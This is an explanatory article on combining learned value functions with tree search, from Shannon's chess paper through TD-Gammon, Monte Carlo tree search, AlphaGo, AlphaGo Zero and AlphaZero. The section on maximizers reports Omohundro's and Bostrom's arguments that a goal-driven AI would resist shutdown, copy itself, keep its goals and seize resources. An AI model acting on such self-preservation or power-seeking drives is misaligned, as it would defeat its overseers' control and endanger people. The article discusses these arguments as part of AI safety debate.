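# Learned value functions combined with explicit search, from AlphaGo to reasoning models

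## Search, evaluation and objectives before AlphaGo

The London laboratory DeepMind built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, then one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo combines a learned value function with explicit search. The value function is a neural network that estimates the likely outcome of the game from a board position. The search is a programmed procedure that tries possible continuations and compares them using those estimates. Researchers have since applied the same combination to chess, video games and mathematical proof, and have adapted it for language models.

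A program that picks the option with the highest score is optimizing that score, and how good the results are depends on whether the score measures what its designers wanted. Concerns about this predate AlphaGo, as do the two parts of its design, learned value functions and explicit search.

### A game tree with numbers

Suppose White is to move in a game like chess and has three legal moves, A, B and C, and Black has two replies to each. The program cannot look past these replies, so it scores each of the six resulting positions in units of one pawn, with positive scores where White stands better.

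| White's move | Black's first reply | Black's second reply | Result if Black replies well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +13 | −7 |
| C | −6 | +2 | −6 |

The largest number in the table is +13, but White can get there only if Black blunders. A sensible program therefore assumes that Black will pick the smallest number in each row, and plays the move whose smallest number is largest. Here that move is A, worth +1. This procedure is called minimax. The mathematician Claude Shannon set it out for computers in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the paper that founded computer chess, which includes a slightly larger tree with the same three results, +1, −7 and −6.

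Most of the vocabulary of the field fits onto this tree. A state is a position together with whose turn it is, and an action is a move. A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability; minimax yields a policy that puts all the probability on A. A reward is the number that the system receives for an outcome, such as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Martin and Sandholm (2024), in *AlphaZeroES*, write the total reward from time t onward, which they call the return, as

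R(t) = r(t) + γ(t) · R(t+1),

where r(t) is the reward at that step and γ(t) is a discount factor that drops to zero when the game ends. In chess or Go every r(t) is zero until the last move, so the return is simply the result of the game. A value function estimates the return to be expected from a given state onward.

The six numbers in the table come from an evaluation function, an approximation of the value function that a person writes or a program learns. They are not rewards, because the game has not ended at those positions. How much the evaluation matters depends on how far the program can look ahead. Shannon pointed out that with an exact evaluation, a machine could play perfectly by looking one move ahead and choosing the best position. A machine that could follow every line to the end of the game would need no evaluation, because it would reach only wins, draws and losses. Neither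 is feasible in chess. Assuming about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of about 40 moves a side, Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 variations, which a machine checking one per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to work through. Practical programs have to combine a limited search with an imperfect evaluation, and much of the history that follows concerns how to divide the work between them.

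### Evaluation functions from Shannon to Deep Blue

Shannon offered a specimen evaluation "only for illustrative purposes", which in outline runs:

f(P) = material + 0.1 × mobility − 0.5 × weak pawns + …

Each term is White's total minus Black's. In the material term, a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Mobility is the number of legal moves, and the weak pawns are those that are doubled, backward or isolated. The king counts 200 so that the formula accounts for checkmate, though any number larger than everything else combined would do.

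A formula like this fails in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, f(P) scores White as a queen ahead when the position is actually level. Shannon proposed searching forcing lines until the position became quiet, and only then evaluating it. He also saw that a program examining every line to a fixed depth, which he called type A, would waste nearly all its computation. Searching three moves for each side required about a billion evaluations, which would take more than 16 minutes at one per microsecond. By contrast, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot had studied a chess master who chose a move after considering 44 positions. Shannon's type B program would therefore use a second function, h(P, M), to decide whether move M in position P was worth exploring. He proposed writing this function by hand too, with high values for checks and captures.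 AlphaGo later used a trained network for a similar purpose.

Shannon thought the chief weakness of his design was that the machine would not learn from its mistakes, and he suggested that a higher-level program might change the coefficients according to the results of games. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built something close to this for checkers. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that used minimax and a weighted sum of board features, and adjusted the weights itself. It used 16 features at a time, from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied. In self-play, one copy, Alpha, changed its weights after every move, while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed during each game. When Alpha won, Beta took on Alpha's weights.

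Alpha stored the score its formula gave a position. At its next turn, it computed a new score by looking several moves ahead and carrying the result back up the tree, then subtracted the old score from the new one. If the difference was positive, the first score had probably been too low, so Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour. The deeper search thus supplied the target towards which the quick evaluation moved. After 28 games, players described the program as better than average, although Samuel conceded that the learning was erratic. Samuel's later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, replaced the weighted sum with tables that could capture interactions between features, but the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

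Samuel set the term for piece advantage himself and did not let the program change it, because it defined the program's task. He observed that if the term's sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them. He gave a second reason in a footnote. The learning rule rewarded agreement between an early score and a later one, so a formula that merely counted the squares on the board would satisfy this rule perfectly while having nothing to do with good play. The piece term ruled that out. The first well-known program to learn its own evaluation therefore already needed a human judgement about what counts as doing well, to keep it from satisfying its learning rule in a meaningless way.

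For the next four decades, chess programmers put their effort into search instead. Alpha-beta pruning let their programs skip much of the tree without changing the answer. In the table above, once the program has calculated that A is worth +1 and found that Black can answer B with a move worth −7, it can skip Black's other reply to B, because B is already worse than A. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997, carried this approach furthest. *Deep Blue* (2002), a paper by its builders Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, reports that the machine examined between 100 million and 200 million positions a second on special-purpose chips. Its evaluation was a much larger version of Shannon's formula, with roughly 8,000 features that the team and its grandmaster advisers had chosen and weighted largely by hand.

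### TD-Gammon

The dice in backgammon ruled out this approach. Each turn has 21 possible rolls with about 20 legal plays for each, so the tree branches several hundred ways at every step, compared with 30 to 40 in chess and 8 to 10 in checkers. Deep search was impractical, so a program's strength depended on its evaluation function. Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, first trained a neural network called Neurogammon on recorded games by experts. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes its successor, TD-Gammon, which learned by playing against itself.

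The network took in a position and put out its estimate of the chance of each result: a plain win or a double-stake win for either side. To move, the program scored every position that it could reach with the roll and took the best. The temporal-difference method, which Richard Sutton had developed, then changed the network's weights w after each play:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇Y(k), summed over k from 1 to t.

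Y(t) is the network's estimate at step t, and α is a small number that sets the size of the change. The gradient ∇Y(k) gives the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate for position k. Suppose the network gives White a 55% chance of winning and, one play later, 65%. The later estimate is probably better because it is nearer the end of the game, so the update raises the earlier estimate a little towards it. The update also corrects the estimates for positions before that, with the correction multiplied by λ for each step back. If λ is 0.7, a position one step back gets 0.7 of the correction and a position two steps back gets 0.49. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1).

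That last step removes the need for Samuel's fixed term. Estimates can agree with each other and still contradict the result of the game. The reward, which in backgammon is the score, ties the whole sequence of estimates to that result, so nobody has to say in advance which features are good.

The network began with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of plays. After 200,000 games, a version with 40 internal units and only the raw board as input reached Neurogammon's level. *Temporal Difference Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Tesauro, 1992) had already reported that such networks surpassed comparable ones trained on a massive set of expert data. Adding Neurogammon's hand-made features produced TD-Gammon 1.0, which lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players. Version 2.0, which trained for longer and searched two plies deep (a ply is one side's turn),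 lost 7 points over 38 games. Training and search both improved between these two versions, so the match scores do not separate their effects. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Tesauro expected a third ply to remove many of the remaining errors in the endgame, where exact calculation matters more than judgement.

The estimates were often off by a tenth of a point, which is more than the difference between a master's move and a mediocre one. The program still chose well because the positions it compared on any one turn were very similar, so the network made nearly the same error on each and the errors cancelled out. A value function that ranks neighbouring options well may therefore be wrong in absolute terms, so good play is limited evidence that its estimates are accurate.

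TD-Gammon also combined two schools of AI by using a connectionist network to evaluate positions, where the symbolic tradition had used a formula. Symbolic AI, as Allen Newell and Herbert Simon formulated it, held that intelligence consists in manipulating explicit symbols according to rules, and that solving a problem consists largely of searching through possible solutions. Connectionism held that intelligent behaviour can arise from many simple units whose connection strengths change with experience, without anyone writing down the rules. Look-ahead search belonged to the first school and learned evaluation to the second. Samuel had drawn much the same contrast in 1959, when he set the "Neural-Net Approach" aside as too far from practical use and chose a highly organized program that learned only specific things. The division was never complete, since his checkers player learned without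 a neural network.

### Go and random playouts

Few people could repeat the result in other games. Tesauro suspected that backgammon was unusually well suited to his method. The dice forced the program into varied positions and ensured that even random games ended. Self-play in checkers and Go, which have no dice, had produced strategies that worked only against themselves. Backgammon also has simple rules of thumb, such as "exposed pieces are bad", that are enough to play better than most beginners, so the network had something easy to learn first. He guessed that chess and Go would offer nothing comparable.

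Go was hard for search as well. On the full 19 by 19 board, a player has around 250 legal moves in a typical position. Three moves by each side therefore give about 2 × 10^14 possible sequences, some 300,000 times as many as in chess. Nobody could write a good evaluation function to cut the search short. All stones are alike, so there is no material to count as Shannon counted queens and rooks. The value of a group of stones depends on whether it will survive. A stone on the far side of the board may determine this, and the outcome may become clear only fifty moves later.

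Programmers got around this by no longer evaluating unfinished positions. Backgammon experts already settled disputes over a move by having a computer play the position out thousands of times with different dice rolls and comparing the average results. They trusted these results even when the program was a mediocre player. A Go program can similarly play random moves until the board is full, count the territory, which is easy at that point, and repeat. The average result of these playouts replaces an evaluation function and is based on actual rewards instead of an expert's formula.

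Averaging over random replies can favour a bad move. In the table above, random replies by Black would make move B worth +3, the mean of −7 and +13, and move A only +2, so a program that averaged would choose B despite Black's strong reply. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) corrects this by combining playouts with a growing tree. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the tree downwards, favouring moves that have done well so far for the side making them. When it leaves the tree, it adds a new position, plays out the rest at random and passes the result back to every move along the path. If a move has an average Q over N simulations and the new result is G, the average becomes (N·Q + G)/(N + 1), the same running update that Martin and Sandholm give for modern versions. As simulations accumulate, a growing share of those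 passing through B follow Black's strong reply. Once nine in ten do so, the average for B has fallen from +3 to −5. Coulom designed his rule for passing results back so that it moves gradually from averaging to minimax as the number of simulations grows.

There remains the matter of how to prefer good moves without neglecting ones that were merely unlucky at first. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári answered it in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), borrowing from the mathematics of gamblers who must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. Their rule, UCT, picks the move with the highest

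Q + c · √(ln N_total / N),

where N_total is the number of simulations that have reached the position, N is the number that tried this move, and c sets how much to explore. Take c = 1 and 100 simulations. A move that has won 60% of 80 tries scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84, and one that has won 50% of 20 tries scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the next simulation goes to the second move despite its poorer record. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the chance of settling on a wrong move at the root shrinks to zero as simulations increase. The proof says nothing about how many simulations a real game of Go would need.

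Practical results came quickly. Coulom's program Crazy Stone won the gold medal on the small 9 by 9 board at the 2006 Computer Olympiad. *MoGo*, a set of slides from that December by Gelly, Wang and colleagues (2006), reports that their program, which used UCT, entered its first tournaments in July and ranked first on the main Go server for computers by early August. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*, by Gelly and Silver, reports that MoGo later became the first program to reach dan, or master, level on the small board. David Silver went on to lead the AlphaGo project. Progress was slower on the full board, where Crazy Stone had a head start of four stones when it beat the professional Yoshio Ishida in 2013. Random playouts give a noisy estimate of a position that skilled players would play quite differently, which left room for neural networks to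 provide a better one.

### The argument about maximizers

While Go programmers were improving their playouts, a few writers were asking what would happen if a program of this general kind became far more capable and acted in the wider world. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, opened *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that without special precautions the robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. This behavior doesn't require malice or a programming error in the usual sense, because plans that include these steps score higher on the robot's goal. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, and it wins more of them with more computing power.

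The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He maintained that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not have sensible aims. He also argued that systems with a wide range of final goals would share instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, keeping their present final goals, and gaining knowledge and resources, because these would help them achieve their final goals. In one of his examples, an AI given the task of settling the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, converts the Solar System into computing hardware, including the people in it.

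The argument depends on a fixed objective that omits something people care about, and an optimizer strong enough to find plans where the omission matters. Samuel's give-away checkers is a harmless example, in which the objective is wrong and better learning makes the play worse from the designer's point of view. It is harmless because the program can only choose checkers moves. Deep Blue was a true maximizer, with a fixed scoring function and a formidable search, but it could compare only sequences of legal chess moves, none of which could shut down a rival or buy more chips. Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about systems that can represent the world outside the game, including themselves, and search over actions in it. Neither showed that training would produce a system with a stable objective and a procedure that uses it to choose actions, so a critic can accept their reasoning about maximizers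 and still doubt that anyone will build such a system.

That doubt depends partly on when the optimizing takes place. Direct optimization computes a good action for the present case by comparing options when the case arises, as Deep Blue did when it examined billions of positions before a single move. Amortized optimization learns a mapping from situations to good actions in advance, so that little computation remains when a case arises. For example, a network trained on many games can produce a move after one pass over the board. Omohundro's robot optimizes directly, and safety researchers later built an argument on the difference between the two methods. TD-Gammon falls somewhere between them. Tesauro described it as using its computing power for training beforehand instead of for deep search during play, yet at every turn it still listed the legal plays, scored them all and chose the one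 with the highest score.

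## AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, 2016–2018

By 2015 the best Go programs combined Monte Carlo tree search with simple learned policies that picked out likely moves, and they played like strong amateurs. They evaluated unfinished positions with playouts, which continued the game to its end using rather crude moves. DeepMind trained deep neural networks to propose moves and evaluate positions, and used them to guide the tree search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the resulting program, AlphaGo. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used neither human games nor playouts, and AlphaZero then applied almost the same algorithm to chess and shogi.

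### AlphaGo's networks

The first network learned to predict human moves. DeepMind trained a 13-layer network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, adjusting it to raise the probability of the move the player had chosen. In positions held back from training, the network's first choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier system from another group. This policy network replaces Shannon's handwritten function h(P, M).

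One pass through the network took 3 milliseconds, too long for playing thousands of games to the end. The team therefore trained a second, much simpler policy on small patterns of stones. It matched the human move only 24.2% of the time but chose each move in 2 microseconds, 1,500 times faster than the network.

Predicting what a person would play is not the same as winning. In the next stage, DeepMind copied the large policy network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from learning tricks that worked against only one opponent. After each game, the training changed the weights ρ for every move a played in a position s:

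Δρ ∝ z · ∇ log p(a|s),

where z is +1 if the player who made the move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The gradient is the direction that makes the move more probable, so the update makes all the winner's moves a little more likely and all the loser's moves a little less. Any one game gives credit to some bad moves and blame to some good ones, but over many games the good moves turn up more often on the winning side. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one that imitated humans. It also won 85% against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for every move while the network did no search at all.

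The last network estimates who will win. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games and found that it memorized them. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network could learn to recognize the game instead of judging the position. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network had played against itself. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

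This value network predicts the result when both sides play like the self-play policy, not the result of perfect play. A single evaluation was nearly as accurate as averaging many games played out by the strong policy network, and it used 15,000 times less computation.

### How AlphaGo searched

AlphaGo used these networks to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. When the search adds a position to the tree, the policy network supplies a prior, the probability of each move before any search. The search prefers moves with high priors at first and shifts towards those that have scored well. At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position s in two ways and mixes them:

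V(s) = (1 − λ) · v(s) + λ · z,

where v(s) is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one fast playout from s, and λ sets the mixture. If the network gives a position +0.2 and the playout ends in a loss, then with λ = 0.5 the position scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.4. One playout is a very noisy guide, but the search averages over many.

Silver and colleagues tested the mixture by removing each half in turn. With the value network alone (λ = 0), AlphaGo was stronger than every other Go program. An even mixture was best, winning at least 95% of its games against the other variants. The researchers suggest that the two estimates complement each other because the value network approximates the result of strong play that is too slow to simulate, while a playout gives an exact result for weaker play.

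The search worked better with priors from the network that imitated humans than with priors from the stronger self-play network. According to the same paper, this is probably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas the self-play network had learned to concentrate on a single best one. The value network, however, did better when trained on the self-play network's games.

### The matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

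In an internal tournament, AlphaGo running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, the strongest program tested with a four-stone head start. In October 2015, a distributed version running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs played Fan Hui, the European champion, and won all five formal games. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap, and some experts had expected this to take another decade. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in that match than Deep Blue had in its chess match against Kasparov.

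Fan Hui held the second of nine professional ranks. Lee Sedol, whom AlphaGo beat in Seoul in March 2016, held the ninth and highest, and had won 18 international titles. Between the matches against Fan and Lee, DeepMind enlarged the networks and changed how it trained the value network, which now learned from fast games that AlphaGo played using search. The team repeated this process several times, so that a better search produced better games to learn from.

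The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game. It placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, when players at that stage normally build along the third and fourth, and several professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. DeepMind said afterwards that AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned to predict human moves, estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. The search selected the move despite this low probability because the positions that followed scored well, and AlphaGo won the game.

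Lee won the fourth game after losing the first three. His 78th move was a wedge between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. AlphaGo had put the odds of that move at about one in ten thousand, according to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. AlphaGo answered badly. Hassabis wrote during the game that the decisive mistake was move 79, but that the value network still put AlphaGo's chances at around 70% then, and that its estimate collapsed only around move 87. Searching further does not help much if the evaluation makes the same error throughout the part of the tree that the search reaches. AlphaGo then played several moves that commentators found senseless, and resigned.

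### One network and no human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, began from random play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program with one neural network in place of AlphaGo's several. The network f takes in a position s and puts out a pair:

(p, v) = f(s).

Here p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The number v lies between −1 and +1 and estimates the result for the player to move, so +0.5 corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. The two outputs share all but the last few of the network's layers.

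AlphaGo Zero also used simpler input than AlphaGo, which had relied on hand-designed features. The new program received only the stones in the current and seven preceding positions, and whose turn it was. It needed the preceding positions because Go forbids certain repetitions. The team still supplied the rules, a way to score finished games, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game. During search, the network evaluated each newly reached position without a playout.

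DeepMind trained four networks on the same set of games to measure the effect of the new design. Replacing AlphaGo's older layers with residual ones, which add each block's input to its output and so make very deep networks easier to train, gained over 600 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess and Go players. Merging the policy and value networks into one gained about 600 more. The merged network predicted moves slightly less accurately but results more accurately. Part of AlphaGo Zero's improvement therefore came from the network design, which would also have helped a program trained on human games.

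### One simulation, step by step

For each position s in the tree and each legal move a, AlphaGo Zero keeps a prior P(s,a), a count N(s,a) of the simulations that have taken the move, and their average value Q(s,a). During training it ran 1,600 simulations before every move. Each had four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the position on the board, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest score, until it arrives at a position that it has not yet evaluated.
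2. **Expansion.** It adds that position to the tree, with N = 0 and Q = 0 for every legal move.
3. **Evaluation.** The network produces p and v for the new position. The probabilities p become the priors of its moves.
4. **Backup.** The program returns along the path. It adds 1 to N for every move it took and updates Q to include v, counted from the point of view of whichever side made the move.

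The score in the selection step is

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where the total counts visits to all the moves from s, and the constant c sets how much to explore. AlphaGo had used nearly the same rule. Like UCT, it adds a bonus for moves that the search has neglected, but it multiplies this bonus by the prior, so the search spends its early simulations where the network points. The bonus shrinks as a move collects visits, and the average value gradually takes over.

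Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has run 16 simulations from it, and c is 1.5. The square root of 16 is 4.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.5 × 0.6 × 4 / 11 = 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Second | 0.3 | 5 | 0.55 | 1.5 × 0.3 × 4 / 6 = 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.5 × 0.1 × 4 / 2 = 0.30 | 0.90 |

The next simulation explores the third move, which has the highest score. But if the search stopped now, the program would play the first move, because it picks the move with the most visits, not the highest value. The third move's value of 0.60 comes from a single evaluation. If the next simulation returns 0.40, the average drops to 0.50, the bonus to 0.21 and the score to 0.71, so the search explores the second move next. A move can collect many visits only if its score stays high as the search examines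 it further, so the visit count is a safer guide than an average over one or two evaluations.

The rule may also explain how a search can overlook a strong but surprising move. With c = 1.5 and 10,000 visits to a position, an untried move with a prior of 0.1 has a bonus of 15, while one with a prior of 0.0001 has a bonus of 0.015. With a million visits, the second bonus rises to 0.15. The search visits the current position more often than any position below it, so it is more likely to try an improbable move there than as an opponent's reply several moves later. This fits both AlphaGo's discovery of move 37 and its failure to prepare for Lee's move 78, but it does not explain AlphaGo's bad reply after Lee played that move.

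AlphaGo Zero converts the visit counts into a policy π:

π(a) ∝ N(s,a)^(1/τ).

When the temperature τ is 1, each move's probability is proportional to its visit count, which gives 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25% in the example. As τ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most visited move. In training, DeepMind used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each game to produce varied positions, and then a value close to zero. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the root of the tree, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search might try any legal move, even one with a prior close to zero.

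### Search as the teacher

The policy π that comes out of the search is usually much stronger than the probabilities p that went in, and AlphaGo Zero learns from the difference. The program plays a game against itself, searching before every move. For each position it stores the search probabilities π and, once the game is over, the result z, which is +1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

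loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + k · ‖θ‖².

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. The third, scaled by a small constant k, discourages large weights and helps prevent memorization. For example, suppose the network starts with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three moves, and a long search gives them 20%, 70% and 10% of the visits. The second term is then 1.18, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network learned to match the search's probabilities. The next search from a similar position would then begin with the highest prior on the better move.

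Anthony, Tian and Barber, at University College London, had independently developed the same loop, which they called expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). The search is a slow but strong expert, and the network is an apprentice that learns to imitate it. An apprentice normally cannot surpass the expert it imitates, but here the improved apprentice guides the search, which makes the expert stronger too. By concentrating on one position, the search can find a line of play far from anything the network would suggest, and the network then generalizes what the search found to positions that nobody has searched.

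Anthony and colleagues tested the idea on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, using a 9 by 9 board and far less computing power than DeepMind. A search guided by a network trained to imitate plain tree search won 97% of games against the unguided version. The network halved the speed of the search, but speed mattered much less than guidance, since doubling the number of unguided simulations raised the win rate only to 56%. In the full loop, apprentices from late in training comfortably beat the experts that had taught earlier apprentices, even though apprentices play without searching. Expert iteration also learned faster and more steadily than the method AlphaGo had used to improve its policy network. They attributed this to the search, which considers several replies to each move and so avoids settling on plans that work only against the current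 opponent.

One experiment helps explain why AlphaGo Zero is trained to imitate the whole distribution of visits rather than just the chosen move. Networks trained on each kind of target predicted the search's choice about equally well, with errors of 47.7% and 47.0%, but the one trained on the distribution was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly as good as each other, the search divides its visits between them, so the network incurs only a small penalty for preferring the wrong one. Training can then focus on positions where the choice matters.

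The final Hex program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, an Olympiad champion, when both ran the same number of simulations. A newer version of MoHex was considerably stronger but unavailable for testing, so the claim that the program matched the best Hex programs was tentative. DeepMind used roughly 100,000 times as much computation to train AlphaGo Zero as was used to train the Hex program.

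Samuel's checkers program had already learned to evaluate positions from the results of deeper search, and expert iteration extends this to choosing moves. The search optimizes directly for each position, and training the network to approximate the results without searching amortizes that computation. AlphaGo Zero continues to use both, because each new network becomes the starting point for another round of search.

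### What AlphaGo Zero achieved, with and without search

The first AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours, it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, DeepMind set the two against each other under the conditions of Lee's match in Seoul, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on one machine with 4 of Google's TPU chips, which are built for neural networks, while the older program used 48.

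DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. It predicted 54.3% of professional moves correctly, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's three-day network, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero's network also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. AlphaGo Zero discovered many of the standard corner sequences in professional play and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. Human beginners learn early to read ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

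A second version, with a network twice as deep, trained for 40 days on 29 million games. DeepMind rated it in a tournament with five seconds per move, and included a player that simply took the move to which the network gave the highest probability:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
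| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master used nearly the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but was first trained on human games and kept the handcrafted features and the playouts. It beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 in a separate match with longer thinking times.

On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Without search, the network was therefore only a little weaker than the full program that had beaten a professional two years earlier, with its search spread over 176 graphics chips. With search, the same network gained 2,130 points. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search, which is too rare to check by playing. The figure depends on results against programs of intermediate strength, and such ratings can be unrealistically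 high when programs mostly play closely related programs. Silver and colleagues therefore included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation.

The network rated 3,055 played without search, but it had learned from 29 million games in which the program searched before every move, so its strength is partly a product of search. Commentators soon drew much wider conclusions from AlphaGo Zero about how quickly AI might improve.

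### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

Go suits this kind of network unusually well because its rules are the same everywhere on the board and every game ends in a win or a loss. In chess, by contrast, pawns move only forward, a queen can cross the whole board in one turn, and many games are drawn. In shogi, or Japanese chess, players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number of possible positions in shogi at about 10^71, compared with 10^47 in chess.

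In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) adapted AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi with only modest changes. AlphaZero's value output estimates the expected result, counting a draw as 0, and the program does not use the board's symmetries. AlphaGo Zero had generated its training games with the best network so far, and accepted a new one only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game with the same settings, except that it scaled the random noise to the number of legal moves.

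The opponents were Stockfish, the 2016 world champion among chess programs, and Elmo, the 2017 champion in shogi. Both were distant descendants of Shannon's design, with evaluation functions built from handmade features, alpha-beta search and decades of refinements. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two. Those hours required 5,000 TPUs to generate games and another 64 to train the network, so they show the scale of DeepMind's hardware as much as the speed of the method. The fully trained programs then played matches of 100 games with one minute per move:

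| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero won | Drawn | AlphaZero lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero had White, which moves first, in all but three of its chess wins. In Go, it played the weaker version of AlphaGo Zero, and DeepMind did not repeat the 40-day training run.

In chess, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. In shogi, it searched 40,000, compared with 35 million for Elmo. Shannon had hoped for a selective program of this kind. Extra thinking time improved AlphaZero's play more than it improved Stockfish's or Elmo's.

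The result surprised specialists because earlier chess programs that used Monte Carlo tree search had been much weaker than alpha-beta programs. Silver and colleagues suggested that the difference lies in how each search combines its evaluations. A neural network can represent far more than a weighted sum of features, but it also makes odd mistakes on particular positions. Under minimax, one badly overrated position can decide the result for the whole tree. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. They did not test this explanation by running their network inside an alpha-beta search.

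Chess programmers objected to the conditions of the match. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, said the score by itself did not mean much. DeepMind had given Stockfish 64 processor threads but only 1 gigabyte of memory for storing analysed positions, which he considered far too little for so many threads. The fixed minute per move also prevented Stockfish from saving time on easy moves to use on critical ones, a feature its developers had worked hard on. The version of Stockfish was a year old, and other critics complained that it had no library of opening moves, which chess programs normally use in competition.

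DeepMind answered most of these complaints in its final paper on AlphaZero, published in *Science* in December 2018. In a new match of 1,000 games, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory and tables of perfect endgame play. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and another that used an opening book.

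The two programs still ran on different hardware. AlphaZero used chips designed for neural networks, which would not have helped Stockfish, and Stockfish used ordinary processors, on which AlphaZero would have been extremely slow. Anthony and colleagues had the same problem in Hex, where the relative speed of the programs they compared depended on the machine. The matches between AlphaZero and Stockfish therefore compare complete systems, each on hardware that suited it, and do not measure how well the two methods would use the same amount of computation.

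## What researchers concluded from AlphaGo Zero, 2016–2019

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as having learned Go "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Researchers disagreed about how much of its performance came from this learning and how much came from the tree search that programmers had written. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, also wanted to know how quickly such a method might spread beyond games and whether its training loop could serve as a model for building trustworthy systems.

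### Whether the tree search was built-in knowledge

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, thought the slate was far from blank. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, expressed the abilities of any mind or machine as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e).

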